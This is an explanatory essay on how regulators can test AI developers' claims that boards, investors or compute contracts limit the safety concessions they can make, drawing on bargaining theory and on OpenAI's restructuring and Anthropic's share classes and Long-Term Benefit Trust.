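# Checking AI developers' claims that boards, investors or compute providers limit what they can promise

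## What developers claim, and the five questions to ask

A constraint claim is an AI developer's statement that someone whose consent it needs will not let it agree to something. In December 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made one about its legal form. A nonprofit controlled the business, a cap limited what investors could earn, and OpenAI wanted to change the arrangement. It explained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors were willing to put in money but, at the scale required, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". That may well have been true, but the sentence names no investor or contract, and readers could not tell from it whether OpenAI might have kept more of the old structure.

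A developer can make the same kind of statement about a safety measure. Across the table sits its counterpart, which may be a regulator, a government or another developer, and which wants a concession: a delay before a release, say, or testing by outsiders, or access to records. Behind the developer stand its principals, meaning the parties whose consent it says it needs. Usually these are its board, its investors, or a compute provider, a company that rents out the chips and data centres on which AI models train and run. (Economists use "principal" more narrowly, for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A cloud company is only a supplier, but a developer that blames its cloud contract is treating the supplier as a principal, and the claim needs the same checking.)

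### Why it pays to be unable to concede

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why anyone would want to limit their own options. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), reprinted in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In Schelling's example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller expects him to pay more rather than lose the house. The buyer has to make the limit real. He might bet a third party $5,000, in an enforceable contract, that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him over $1,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller, once he sees the contract, must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer might instead be an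 agent whose board of directors authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Or he could move his business elsewhere, so that a house he liked for its location really is worth only $16,000 to him, though Schelling notes that this gains him nothing.

The tactic works only if the seller can see the limit and cannot easily undo it. Schelling recognized that a contract often fails the second condition. The seller can offer the man who holds the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the man would collect nothing.

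A developer is in the buyer's position if its board cannot say yes, or if the board could say yes but the counterpart has no way of finding out. As long as the counterpart believes the claim, the developer gains as much from a false one as from a true one, and a false claim has the added advantage of leaving the developer free to change its mind.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam gave a larger role to the people behind the negotiator. He described international talks as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each takes it home, where constituents accept or reject it as it stands. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, and it need not involve a vote. If a government promises its creditors austerity and labour unions withhold the cooperation it depends on, ratification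 has failed. Putnam's negotiators can be company managers or union leaders as well as heads of government, so the scheme applies fairly easily to a developer with a board and investors.

The win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would gain approval at Level II, which for a developer means every deal its principals would approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer and a regulator are negotiating how many weeks a new model must wait for outside testing. The regulator will accept no fewer than 4 weeks, and the developer's board would approve up to 12. If the two sides split the difference, they settle on 8. If the board then passes a resolution allowing at most 6, the midpoint falls to 5, and the developer saves three weeks because its board will approve fewer deals. If the board allows at most 3, there is no deal. In general, with a floor of *r* weeks and a ceiling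 of *b*, splitting the difference gives (*r* + *b*)/2. Each week off the ceiling saves the developer half a week, until *b* drops below *r* and no deal is possible.

The developer usually does not know *r*. If it thinks the regulator's floor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 10 weeks, a ceiling of 12 weeks always leaves room for agreement, while a ceiling of 6 does so only half the time. The risk of failing to agree should worry the developer quite a lot if the regulator can then block the release. If the measure is voluntary, the developer can still release on its own schedule, and its principals may prefer that to any agreement on offer. Putnam's general rule is that the less constituents lose from having no agreement, the smaller their win-set. A board's refusal of a voluntary measure may therefore be sincere but still a poor guide to what the same board would refuse under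 threat of a legal order.

Negotiators often use this argument. Putnam reports that during the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators. A British diplomat he quotes called complaints about constraints at home "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". The other side can't easily check these complaints, because each negotiator knows his own constituents better than his opponent does and has a reason to understate what they would accept. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured stimulating his country's economy but pretended to the end to be reluctant. Most of the American officials did not understand his domestic political strategy.

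It is less clear how well the tactic works. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled seeing his ideas confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that his approach led him to misrepresent the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam, which he used as illustrations. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, also notes a gap in the logic, since a smaller win-set can rule out good outcomes for the negotiator as well as bad ones. In his formal model, though, the need for ratification does help in nearly all cases where going without a deal hurts everyone. For someone judging a developer's claim, it is enough that the developer might expect the tactic to work.

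### Forbidden, punished or merely expensive

"We can't" may mean that the principal forbids the concession or would punish it, or that the concession would cost money. All three occur in the house example, where the agent's directors forbid the higher price, the bet adds a penalty for agreeing to it, and moving the business away changes what the house is worth.

Whether someone can prohibit a developer from doing something depends on their authority, which a document normally settles. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is about to sell shares to the public, but it could hardly say that these shareholders forbid a delay. Each publicly sold share carries one vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the co-founders' own company will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the public can never outvote it on those matters. L.A. Times' *Anthropic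 says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) slightly overstates this when it describes the share structure as leaving public shareholders no voice in running the company.

Investors who have no formal power to forbid a promise could still punish the company for making it, for example by selling their shares. A claim about punishment is a prediction of what somebody will do. OpenAI's statement of December 2024 is a claim of this kind, even though it uses the word "need". Fortune (2024) described the people OpenAI had to appease as potential investors, who may have declined earlier because of the structure and the profit cap. Potential investors cannot forbid anything, but they can withhold their money, which might hurt a company short of capital just as badly. Checking the claim then means asking whether they would do so and whether others would invest in their place.

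A developer can claim that a promise would be costly without claiming that a board, investor or compute provider opposes it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, which averages about $0.9 billion a month. The Wall Street Journal's account of the filing, which thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the service, which makes this a take-or-pay contract. If Anthropic delayed a new model's release by two months, it would still have to pay Amazon, without whatever the model would have earned towards the bills. The loss could be large, but those terms don't amount to Amazon forbidding the delay, and Anthropic could decide to bear the loss.

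What a counterpart can usefully do next depends on whether the developer cites a prohibition, a threatened punishment or lost revenue. If the developer cites a prohibition, the counterpart can ask for the document that contains it. If the developer cites a threatened punishment, the counterpart can sometimes raise it with the principal directly, as Schelling's seller does with the holder of the bet. Schelling called that kind of penalty a "transfer cost" because the money would go to a person who can agree to forgo it. Nobody can waive lost revenue, but the counterpart can ask for a shorter delay or conclude that the safety measure is worth the lost revenue.

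### The five questions

The same questions apply to a board, an investor and a compute provider.

1. Is the limit written down? A developer can show its counterpart a charter, a contract or a board resolution. It cannot show an understanding. Schelling remarked that penalties for fraud make a tax return better evidence of a person's income, and a prospectus (the disclosure document, also called a Form S-1, that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public) has the same advantage over a press statement. Unwritten limits can be real. An investor's temper rarely appears in a contract. The developer then has to offer some other evidence.

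2. Does it cover this concession? Plenty of limits are genuine and beside the point. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. That duty is in writing and it is law. It does not settle whether a particular model may wait six weeks for testing.

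3. Would the principal use its power? Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that followed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. Whether it would do so is a question about the people on its board, and their past conduct is the best evidence. Boards also divide. Putnam found that at Bonn each of the key governments contained a faction that wanted the very policy foreigners were demanding, and that outside pressure helped it to win. A developer's board may contain such a faction too, in which case "the board won't allow it" describes the present majority at most.

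4. Who can waive or amend it, and how fast? A waiver is a principal's decision not to enforce a limit it could enforce. Schelling's directors were useful to the buyer because they could not meet for months, and his example of a government bound by legislation depends on Congress not reconvening in time. A board that can hold a call this afternoon provides nothing of the sort. The power to override may also lie with somebody else entirely. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of trustees that elects a majority of the company's directors.

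5. When does it end? Anthropic's contracts for computing power with SpaceXAI run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times, and its agreement with Amazon runs to 2036, so an excuse that rests on the SpaceXAI contracts has a much shorter life. Where a limit has an end date, the counterpart can ask for a promise that takes effect the day after.

Satisfactory answers to all five questions establish that a limit exists and would hold, but not that it is why the developer refuses a concession. A limit is a binding constraint only if it changes what the developer would otherwise agree to, and a developer that dislikes the concession for its own reasons would refuse it anyway. One way to test whether the limit is binding is to propose a version of the concession that the limit clearly doesn't cover. If the developer refuses that too, the limit was not its only reason, and may not have been a reason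 at all.

### Citing the same principal as an assurance

Developers also cite their principals for the opposite purpose, to persuade a counterpart that they will keep a safety promise. Putnam saw the American delegation do both at once in 1978. It worked hard to convince the other governments that severe domestic constraints on energy policy limited what President Carter could promise, and that he could deliver what he did promise. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a party breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, where it cannot get the deal approved at home. A party that wants to get out of a promise has an incentive to blame its constituents.

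Anthropic could cite its duty as a public benefit corporation for either purpose, mentioning its stockholders' financial interests when it declines an expensive delay and its public purpose when it asks a government to rely on its word. OpenAI has cited different principals for the two purposes. After telling the public what investors needed, it announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the restructured business, and that under the new company's charter and governance, safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". Not For Private Gain had in effect asked the question about written limits when it responded to an earlier version of the plan. The group pointed out that OpenAI's old operating agreement obliged the company by contract to advance its charitable mission above all else, and that the proposed structure would by default have contained no such enforceable duty.

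An assurance needs the same five checks as an excuse, and the answers have to be consistent. A board that can lift a limit in an afternoon can drop a safety promise just as quickly. If Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trustees, the trustees have no final power to block a concession or to guarantee one. The consequences of a mistake do differ. A counterpart that believes a false excuse settles for less than it could have had, but it knows what it got. One that believes a false assurance relies on a protection that does not exist, and will probably find out only when the developer breaks the promise.

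## How far to believe a claim made without proof

A regulator asks a developer to hold a new model back for 12 weeks of outside testing. The developer replies that its board will accept only 6, but shows no document to support this. The regulator has to decide whether to settle for 6 weeks or insist on 12.

Suppose the regulator makes one final demand, values every week of delay equally, and gets nothing if the talks fail. A developer whose board really won't allow more than 6 weeks must refuse 12, while one that is bluffing would accept 12 rather than let the talks fail. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Settling brings 6 weeks for certain. Insisting on 12 brings 12 weeks if the claim is false and nothing if it is true, for an average of (1 − *p*) × 12. The regulator should therefore insist when *p* is below 0.5, because that average is then greater than 6.

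The break-even probability depends on the ceiling the developer claims. If the regulator wants *D* weeks and the developer claims a ceiling of *c*, the regulator should insist when *p*, the probability that the claim is true, is below 1 − *c*/*D*. If the regulator wants 12 weeks, a claimed ceiling of 9 weeks is worth accepting if it is at least 25% likely to be true, but a claimed ceiling of 3 weeks has to be at least 75% likely. A developer that means to bluff therefore has a reason to claim a ceiling only slightly below what the regulator wants.

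The assumption that the regulator gets nothing if negotiations break down suits a voluntary measure. A regulator that can block the release might value a breakdown as highly as 3 weeks of delay, in which case it should insist on 12 weeks whenever *p* is below about 0.67. If it values a breakdown at more than 6 weeks, it should insist whatever it believes. However, some bluffers, who could accept 12 weeks, will refuse anyway. If only 80% of them would give in, and a breakdown is worth nothing to the regulator, the break-even point drops from 0.5 to 0.375. If the regulator can still get the 6 weeks after a refusal, it loses only time by insisting. But a bluffer who foresees this will also refuse 12 weeks, so the regulator will learn very little from the refusal.

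Under these assumptions, it is a mistake for the regulator to compromise at 9 weeks, halfway between the two positions. A developer that is telling the truth has to refuse 9 weeks just as it refuses 12, and one that is bluffing would have agreed to 12. If the developer accepts 9 weeks, the regulator learns that the claim was false.

Negotiators often meet in the middle, which is one reason people make claims that hardly anyone believes. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras, who ruled out backing down on pensions and labour law in May 2015, then in July signed a preliminary agreement that broke almost all his "red lines". Most observers had expected something like this. In Tatur's model, each side can announce a position that has only a small probability of binding it, and the other side sees the announcement but not whether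 it binds. If neither side turns out to be bound and both compromise, they settle somewhere between the two opening positions. Under these conditions, both sides always try to commit, even if the attempt is unlikely to bind them, and the side more likely to be bound gets a larger share. A regulator known for splitting the difference therefore encourages developers to claim that others limit what they can promise, since even an implausible claim moves the midpoint.

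Regulators can also claim to be bound, for instance by a statute, and if both sides' claims are true, they may fail to reach a deal. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, analyzes a version of this problem that goes back to the economist Vincent Crawford. Two players each demand a share of a pie and only afterwards learn whether they can back down. If each has a 40% chance of being stuck, it can be an equilibrium for both to demand 70%, and 16% of the time both are stuck and get nothing. Whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of this outcome. The result assumes that backing down either carries no penalty or is impossible. When Dutta lets the penalty vary smoothly, and both sides face the same penalty and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down, the breakdowns disappear.

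### What the bare claim adds

If a developer loses nothing by making the claim, the claim should not raise the regulator's earlier estimate of *p*. Suppose that 40 developers out of 100 have boards that stop at 6 weeks and the other 60 do not. The 40 will say so, and the 60 will say the same thing because it might save them 6 weeks. All 100 will then have made the claim, and it will still be true of 40 of them.

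Honest developers suffer from this as well. If there is a 40% chance that the limit is real, the regulator should insist on 12 weeks, so in 40 cases out of 100 the talks fail even though both sides would have accepted 6 weeks. Developers whose limits are real therefore have the strongest interest in some means of proof.

In practice, some developers tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. If half of the 60 unbound developers admit that they could accept 12, only 70 developers make the claim, and it is true for 40 of them (57%). That is enough for the regulator to settle for 6, so the honesty of some developers lets the others bluff successfully.

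In *Lying about Delegation*, Sutan and Vranceanu tested something close to a false claim of constraint on 255 participants at a French business school in 2014. One player, the proposer, had 200 units to share with a responder, who could accept the offer or reject it and leave everyone with nothing. The proposer could offer 80 and keep 120. He could hand the decision to a third player, who earned more if she favoured him. Or he could offer 30 himself and tell the responder that the third player had decided, in which case he kept 160 and paid the third player 10 for taking the blame. The responder saw only the offer and the message, so he could not tell whether a low offer came from the third player or from a proposer who was lying.

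If responders always accept an offer of 80, lying pays only when at least three in four accept 30. In a simpler two-player game that Sutan and Vranceanu ran for comparison, 54% accepted 30. Many proposers still lied, though many others stayed honest, and a fifth of the third players refused to take the blame for a decision they had not made. Responders accepted poor offers more readily when lying was possible, and most readily when the third player was free to refuse. This last result makes some sense, because a story is more credible if the person it blames could have refused to go along with it. A developer that names the director or investor who objects risks being contradicted, a risk it would avoid by mentioning only "investors".

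### Adding a check and a penalty

Suppose now that the regulator has some way of checking, which catches a false claim with probability *q*. A developer that gets away with a bluff gains *g*, here the 6 weeks it saves. If the check catches it, it has to accept 12 weeks after all and also pays a penalty *F*. On average the bluff brings (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *F*, and this stops being positive once

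*q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*).

*F* has to be in the same units as *g*, so it is the number of weeks of delay the developer would accept to avoid the penalty. If *g* = 6, the check has to catch half of all bluffs when *F* = 6, but only one in ten when *F* = 54. The penalty might be a fine, liability for a false statement, or damage to the developer's reputation.

Even a check that deters nobody can be useful. In the example of 100 developers, if all 60 unbound ones bluff and the check exposes half of them, 40 of the 70 remaining claims are true. A regulator that would have insisted on 12 weeks can then settle for 6 with some confidence.

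The formula assumes that the developer knows *q* and *F*, that it cares only about the average outcome, and that the regulator believes any claim that passes the check. It also assumes that the check never finds a true claim false. If that happened 5% of the time, with a penalty of 54 weeks, an honest developer would lose 2.7 weeks on average each time it made a true claim about its board, and some developers would keep quiet. A regulator whose checks are crude should therefore be wary of compensating with very large penalties.

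### Limits that nobody else can see

The discussion so far has treated whether the developer has a limit as fixed, but a developer can also create one, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. The regulator should ask whether the developer would bother to create a limit that it cannot show to anybody.

Suppose the developer could ask its board for a secret resolution capping any delay at 6 weeks. The regulator cannot see the resolution, so it will demand the same delay whether or not the board passes it. If the regulator was going to settle for 6 weeks, the developer gets that without the resolution. If it was going to insist on 12 weeks, the resolution blocks a deal the developer would otherwise have accepted. The developer therefore gains nothing from the resolution, and the regulator, which can work this out too, has no reason to expect one.

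*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) argues that contracts outsiders cannot observe do not work as commitments, in the sense that the game has the same Nash equilibria (patterns of play in which nobody gains by changing only their own move) with the contract as without it. The argument requires everyone to know that a contract exists which solves the ordinary problems between the person hiring and the person hired, such as motivating effort. It also requires the two to have the same preferences about income and effort. Katz thought that these conditions would typically fail. When they do, a clause written purely to deal with incentives or to share risk can, as a side effect, commit the agent in dealings with outsiders.

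When a developer claims a limit that the regulator cannot see, the regulator can ask what purpose the limit serves besides bargaining with the regulator. An investor might demand a veto over large spending commitments just to protect its money, and a developer with such an investor could easily be bound in a way it cannot show. A hidden limit that would be useful only in bargaining with the regulator is much harder to believe.

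*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes another way around Katz's result, in which the outsider cannot read the contract but can see that somebody has been hired. In the paper's example, player 1 proposes how to divide $6 by offering player 2 either $1 or $5, and if player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Playing for herself, player 2 takes the $1. She could instead pay an agent to answer for her, under either a tough contract that rewards the agent for refusing $1 or a weak one that rewards the agent for accepting any offer. Player 1 sees the agent but not the contract. He should offer $5 if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is below one in five, because offering $1 earns him $5 only if the contract is weak, while offering $5 earns him $1 for certain.

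Player 2 would gain nothing by paying an agent to accept $1, since she could have accepted it herself. Hiring the agent makes sense only if the contract is tough, so player 1 should offer $5. Koçkesen and Ok show that this reasoning extends to a large class of games, as long as the agent is cheap enough and nobody renegotiates the contract after play begins.

A developer may not be able to use much of this. Every company has a board, so the regulator can't infer what a developer's board has instructed from the fact that it has one. A developer that set up an unusual and costly body with power over its safety decisions would have a better case, because the regulator could ask why it had gone to the trouble.

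Experiments suggest that people do not reliably reason this way. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, had participants play a game of the same kind, in which one person proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. When the responder delegated unobserved, his share fell, because proposers took his delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. One would expect the opposite from Koçkesen and Ok's argument. The proposer's share rose when he used a delegate, whether or not he had a choice about it. Sutan and Vranceanu suggest that responders could no longer blame the proposer, or did not like to punish the delegate. The rise did not come from the delegate committing the proposer to anything. Likewise, a regulator may go easier on a developer that says "the board decided this" even if the regulator has not concluded that the board's decision is final.

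People also seem to deliberately limit their own choices less often than theory predicts. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. In theory they should have added a bonus for sales, which makes a manager compete harder. They rarely did, and they were right, given how the managers behaved. This was only a laboratory market, but the result is a reason to suspect that most real limits on a developer exist for ordinary business reasons.

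### Evidence that is slightly unreliable

Usually the regulator can see some evidence, such as a summary of the board's resolution or a remark by a director. Even nearly perfect evidence, however, may be much less useful than proof. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side's observation is even slightly noisy.

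*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) later tested this with a game that shows why. A leader first chooses to be tough or mild, and a follower then yields or resists. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is mild | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

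If the follower sees the leader's move, she yields to a tough leader and resists a mild one. The leader therefore gets 4.80 by being tough and 3.20 by being mild, so he chooses to be tough. Being tough corresponds to a developer really binding itself. If the follower cannot see the move, the leader does better by being mild, whatever she does.

Suppose now that the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that the leader will be tough, she will treat a report of a mild move as an error and yield anyway. But if she yields regardless of the report, the leader should switch to being mild and collect 6.40, so her certainty was unfounded. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one where the leader is mild and the follower resists, just as if there were no report.

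Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on the words "with certainty". If players can randomise and the noise is small, there is always another equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the example, the leader is tough 99% of the time, so a report of mildness is equally likely to be true or false, and the follower expects 2.80 from either response to it. She yields about 49% of the time after such a report, and always yields after a report of toughness. The chance that she will resist keeps the leader tough. In the same way, a regulator that sees signs that a developer is not bound has to act on them fairly often, even if it expects most developers to be bound. If it always dismissed those signs as errors, developers would have no reason to bind themselves.

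Huck and Müller ran the game at Humboldt University in Berlin with 120 economics students, in three groups of 40. Reports were always right in one group, randomly wrong 1% of the time in another, and randomly wrong 10% of the time in the third. Each group played five rounds, with a new partner every round. Leaders in the two noisy groups learned to be tough, not mild as Bagwell's result implies. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders were tough in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a further session of ten rounds with 10% noise and 11 leaders, it rose from 3 to 9. Followers usually trusted the reports, resisting after a report of toughness in only 16 of 212 cases across the noisy games. The version published in 2000 covers four levels of signal quality and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

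Slightly unreliable evidence seems to be enough for a commitment to work, at least among students playing for about 25 marks each. But the same trust is a weakness in a regulator. In the experiment, an urn produced the errors and neither player could influence it. When a developer summarises its own board's resolution, any errors are likely to be in its favour. A regulator that treats such a summary as 90% reliable because most summaries are may therefore trust it too much.

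Looking also takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's move takes even a little effort or expense, both sides get the same payoffs as if the move were invisible. A follower who is sure what she will find won't look, and a leader who knows this has no reason to do what she expects. As with noise, randomising can restore the commitment's value. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium with randomising that preserves all of that value when the follower can pay for a more precise signal. For a regulator, the practical answer is probably to make inspection routine, or to have the developer supply the document with its claim, so that nobody has to decide each time whether to look.

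### What silence tells

If a developer could prove its limit and doesn't, that is a reason to doubt its claim. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, made this argument about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Sellers with good evidence show it, so buyers think less of those who show nothing, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to show theirs.

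A developer benefits from proving that its ceiling is low. Suppose that each board sets a ceiling of 6, 8, 10 or 12 weeks with equal probability, and that any developer can show its board's resolution at no cost. The regulator asks developers that stay silent for the average of what silent developers could accept. If all were silent, that would be 9 weeks. Developers with ceilings of 6 and 8 cannot accept 9, so they show their resolutions. The silent developers now have ceilings of 10 or 12, so the regulator asks them for 11. Those with a ceiling of 10 then show their resolutions too. Only developers that can accept 12 weeks remain silent, and the regulator can safely ask them for 12.

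The same reasoning applies to partial disclosure. If a developer shows the resolution but not the rules for amending it, the regulator should suspect that amending it is easy.

All this depends on the regulator knowing that proof exists and that the developer is free to show it, and often it knows neither. The limit may come from an unwritten understanding with an investor, or from a contract with a confidentiality clause. A developer with no limit can then falsely claim one, and the regulator can't distinguish it from developers that have a limit but can't prove it.

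How much a lack of proof should count against a developer depends on how many truthful developers could prove their claims. Suppose 100 developers claim a ceiling of 6 weeks, and 60 of them are telling the truth. If none of the 60 can prove it, the lack of proof isn't evidence against any developer, and the regulator should settle for 6 weeks because 60% is above the break-even point of 50%. If half of the 60 can prove it, 30 of the 70 unproven claims are true, or 43%, and the regulator should insist on 12 weeks from any developer without proof. If nine in ten can, only 13% of the unproven claims are true. The share falls to 50% when a third of truthful developers can prove their claims, so the regulator should insist on 12 weeks if more than a third can.

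A regulator should almost never accept a claim about a provision in a company's charter on trust, since a developer that had such a provision could show it. By contrast, few developers could document an investor's displeasure even if it were real, so a lack of proof is only weak evidence against the claim, and the regulator is left with roughly what it believed beforehand.

Confidentiality lies somewhere in between, partly because developers help to write the clauses. A developer that expects to cite a contract in later negotiations may want a reason not to show it. But "the contract is confidential" is itself a constraint claim, and the regulator can ask to see the confidentiality clause. It can also ask who can waive the clause and whether the developer has asked them to. If the developer says it wants to share the contract but has never requested permission, the regulator should lower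 its estimate of *p*.

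## Reading the charter to see who can overrule whom: Anthropic

Determining whether anyone can forbid a concession usually requires several documents, because a company may grant a power in its charter and qualify it in a private agreement. Anthropic is a good example. Its structure is unusual, outsiders have been piecing it together since 2023, and the company had to describe it under threat of legal liability when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

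A reader can trace formal power by working backwards from a decision. If a regulator wanted Anthropic to hold back a model for six weeks, managers could normally agree unless the board of directors stopped them. The next step is to find out who elects and removes the directors, and the last is to find out who can amend the document that grants that power.

### What outsiders could see in 2023

Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, describing it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The trustees serve one-year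 terms and choose their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, but this doesn't give them the power to veto those decisions.

Outsiders could check part of this account. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, keeps each company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) on file and sells copies. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificates and shared them online, and Willison (2026) quotes the company's stated purpose from them. In 2021 that purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later version up to 2024, it was to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The difference may not matter much, but it means Anthropic has already rewritten its stated mission.

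Anthropic did not publish the separate trust agreement that contains the trust's own rules. That was a serious gap, because Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

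Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the size of that supermajority, and Anthropic wrote only of "sufficiently large supermajorities". Critics replied that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026), discussing a paper that compares Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's, called the stockholders' power a kill switch. The number matters because a few large investors might be able to get rid of the trust together if 60% of the votes are enough. If it takes 95%, any holder with slightly more than 5% can prevent that.

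Anthropic included the override because the trust was an experiment. It wanted an arrangement that nobody could easily get around when the stakes were high, but it also thought that few people get something so new right at the first attempt. So it added what it called "failsafe" provisions, and made the required supermajority rise as the trust gained power, because it expected there to be more experience and more at stake by then. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects the stockholders' interests. This seems a fair reason to have an override, since trustees who pick their own successors might otherwise be very hard to correct, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret.

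Anyone who read only the charter would overestimate how well the trust is protected from other stockholders. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the version in force in early October 2026 that lets other stockholders override the trust. The charter allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust consents and a supermajority of several other classes agrees. loops concluded that the power to dismantle the trust must come from the trust agreement, which was still not public. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter and the trust agreement use the same amendment process. Either Anthropic had changed the charter since, or stockholders can override the trust indirectly, for instance by amending the agreement that governs when the trustees consent.

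### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, as expected. The company had priced them at $83 the evening before, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

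The structure that took effect with the listing appears on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised prospectus of November 2. It has five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that only one was for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
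|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

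Class F is a single share that carries 501 votes for every 499 that Class A holders can cast, so issuing more Class A stock doesn't dilute it. The share belongs to Founder LLC, in which each of the seven co-founders has one vote. According to Libnanews' *Antropico*, an account of the final prospectus, a majority of the founders normally decides how to vote the share, though some decisions need more. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. Any four founders therefore usually control 50.1% of the votes, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control them alone.

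The founders also own ordinary stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founder holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, compared with about 980 million shares in the public offering. The founders may vote their Class A shares separately from Class F. If they vote both the same way, their total share of the vote is well above 50.1%.

Class T elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three seats, so a single vacancy can remove the trust's majority. According to loops, one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, its directors could not outvote the rest. thezvi warns that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the others. A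 counterpart should count the directors in office and check how each was chosen.

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Shares that a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer generally become voting Class A shares, but Class F adjusts to that too. The law gives Class N holders a vote mostly on changes to the rights of their own class, and delaying a model changes none of those rights.

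The founders' control can end. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, and Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. Libnanews reports that the trigger is a fall to three founders, which could bring the change forward by years. The charter would show which number is right. Either way, the founders would keep their votes for about 18 months after their number fell too low.

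### Who can overrule the trust

The share classes fit thezvi's reading that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Class E lets employees vote only on a few special matters, and it expires when Class F does. thezvi adds that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity. If changing the trust is one of those matters, the employees who can help the founders do it are mostly those who have pledged a lot of stock.

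This would be a big change from 2023, when the override was meant to protect stockholders. An investor who wants to overrule the trust would now have to persuade the founders and the staff. The trust would become even harder to overrule after the founders left, because Class F and Class E would both be gone. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

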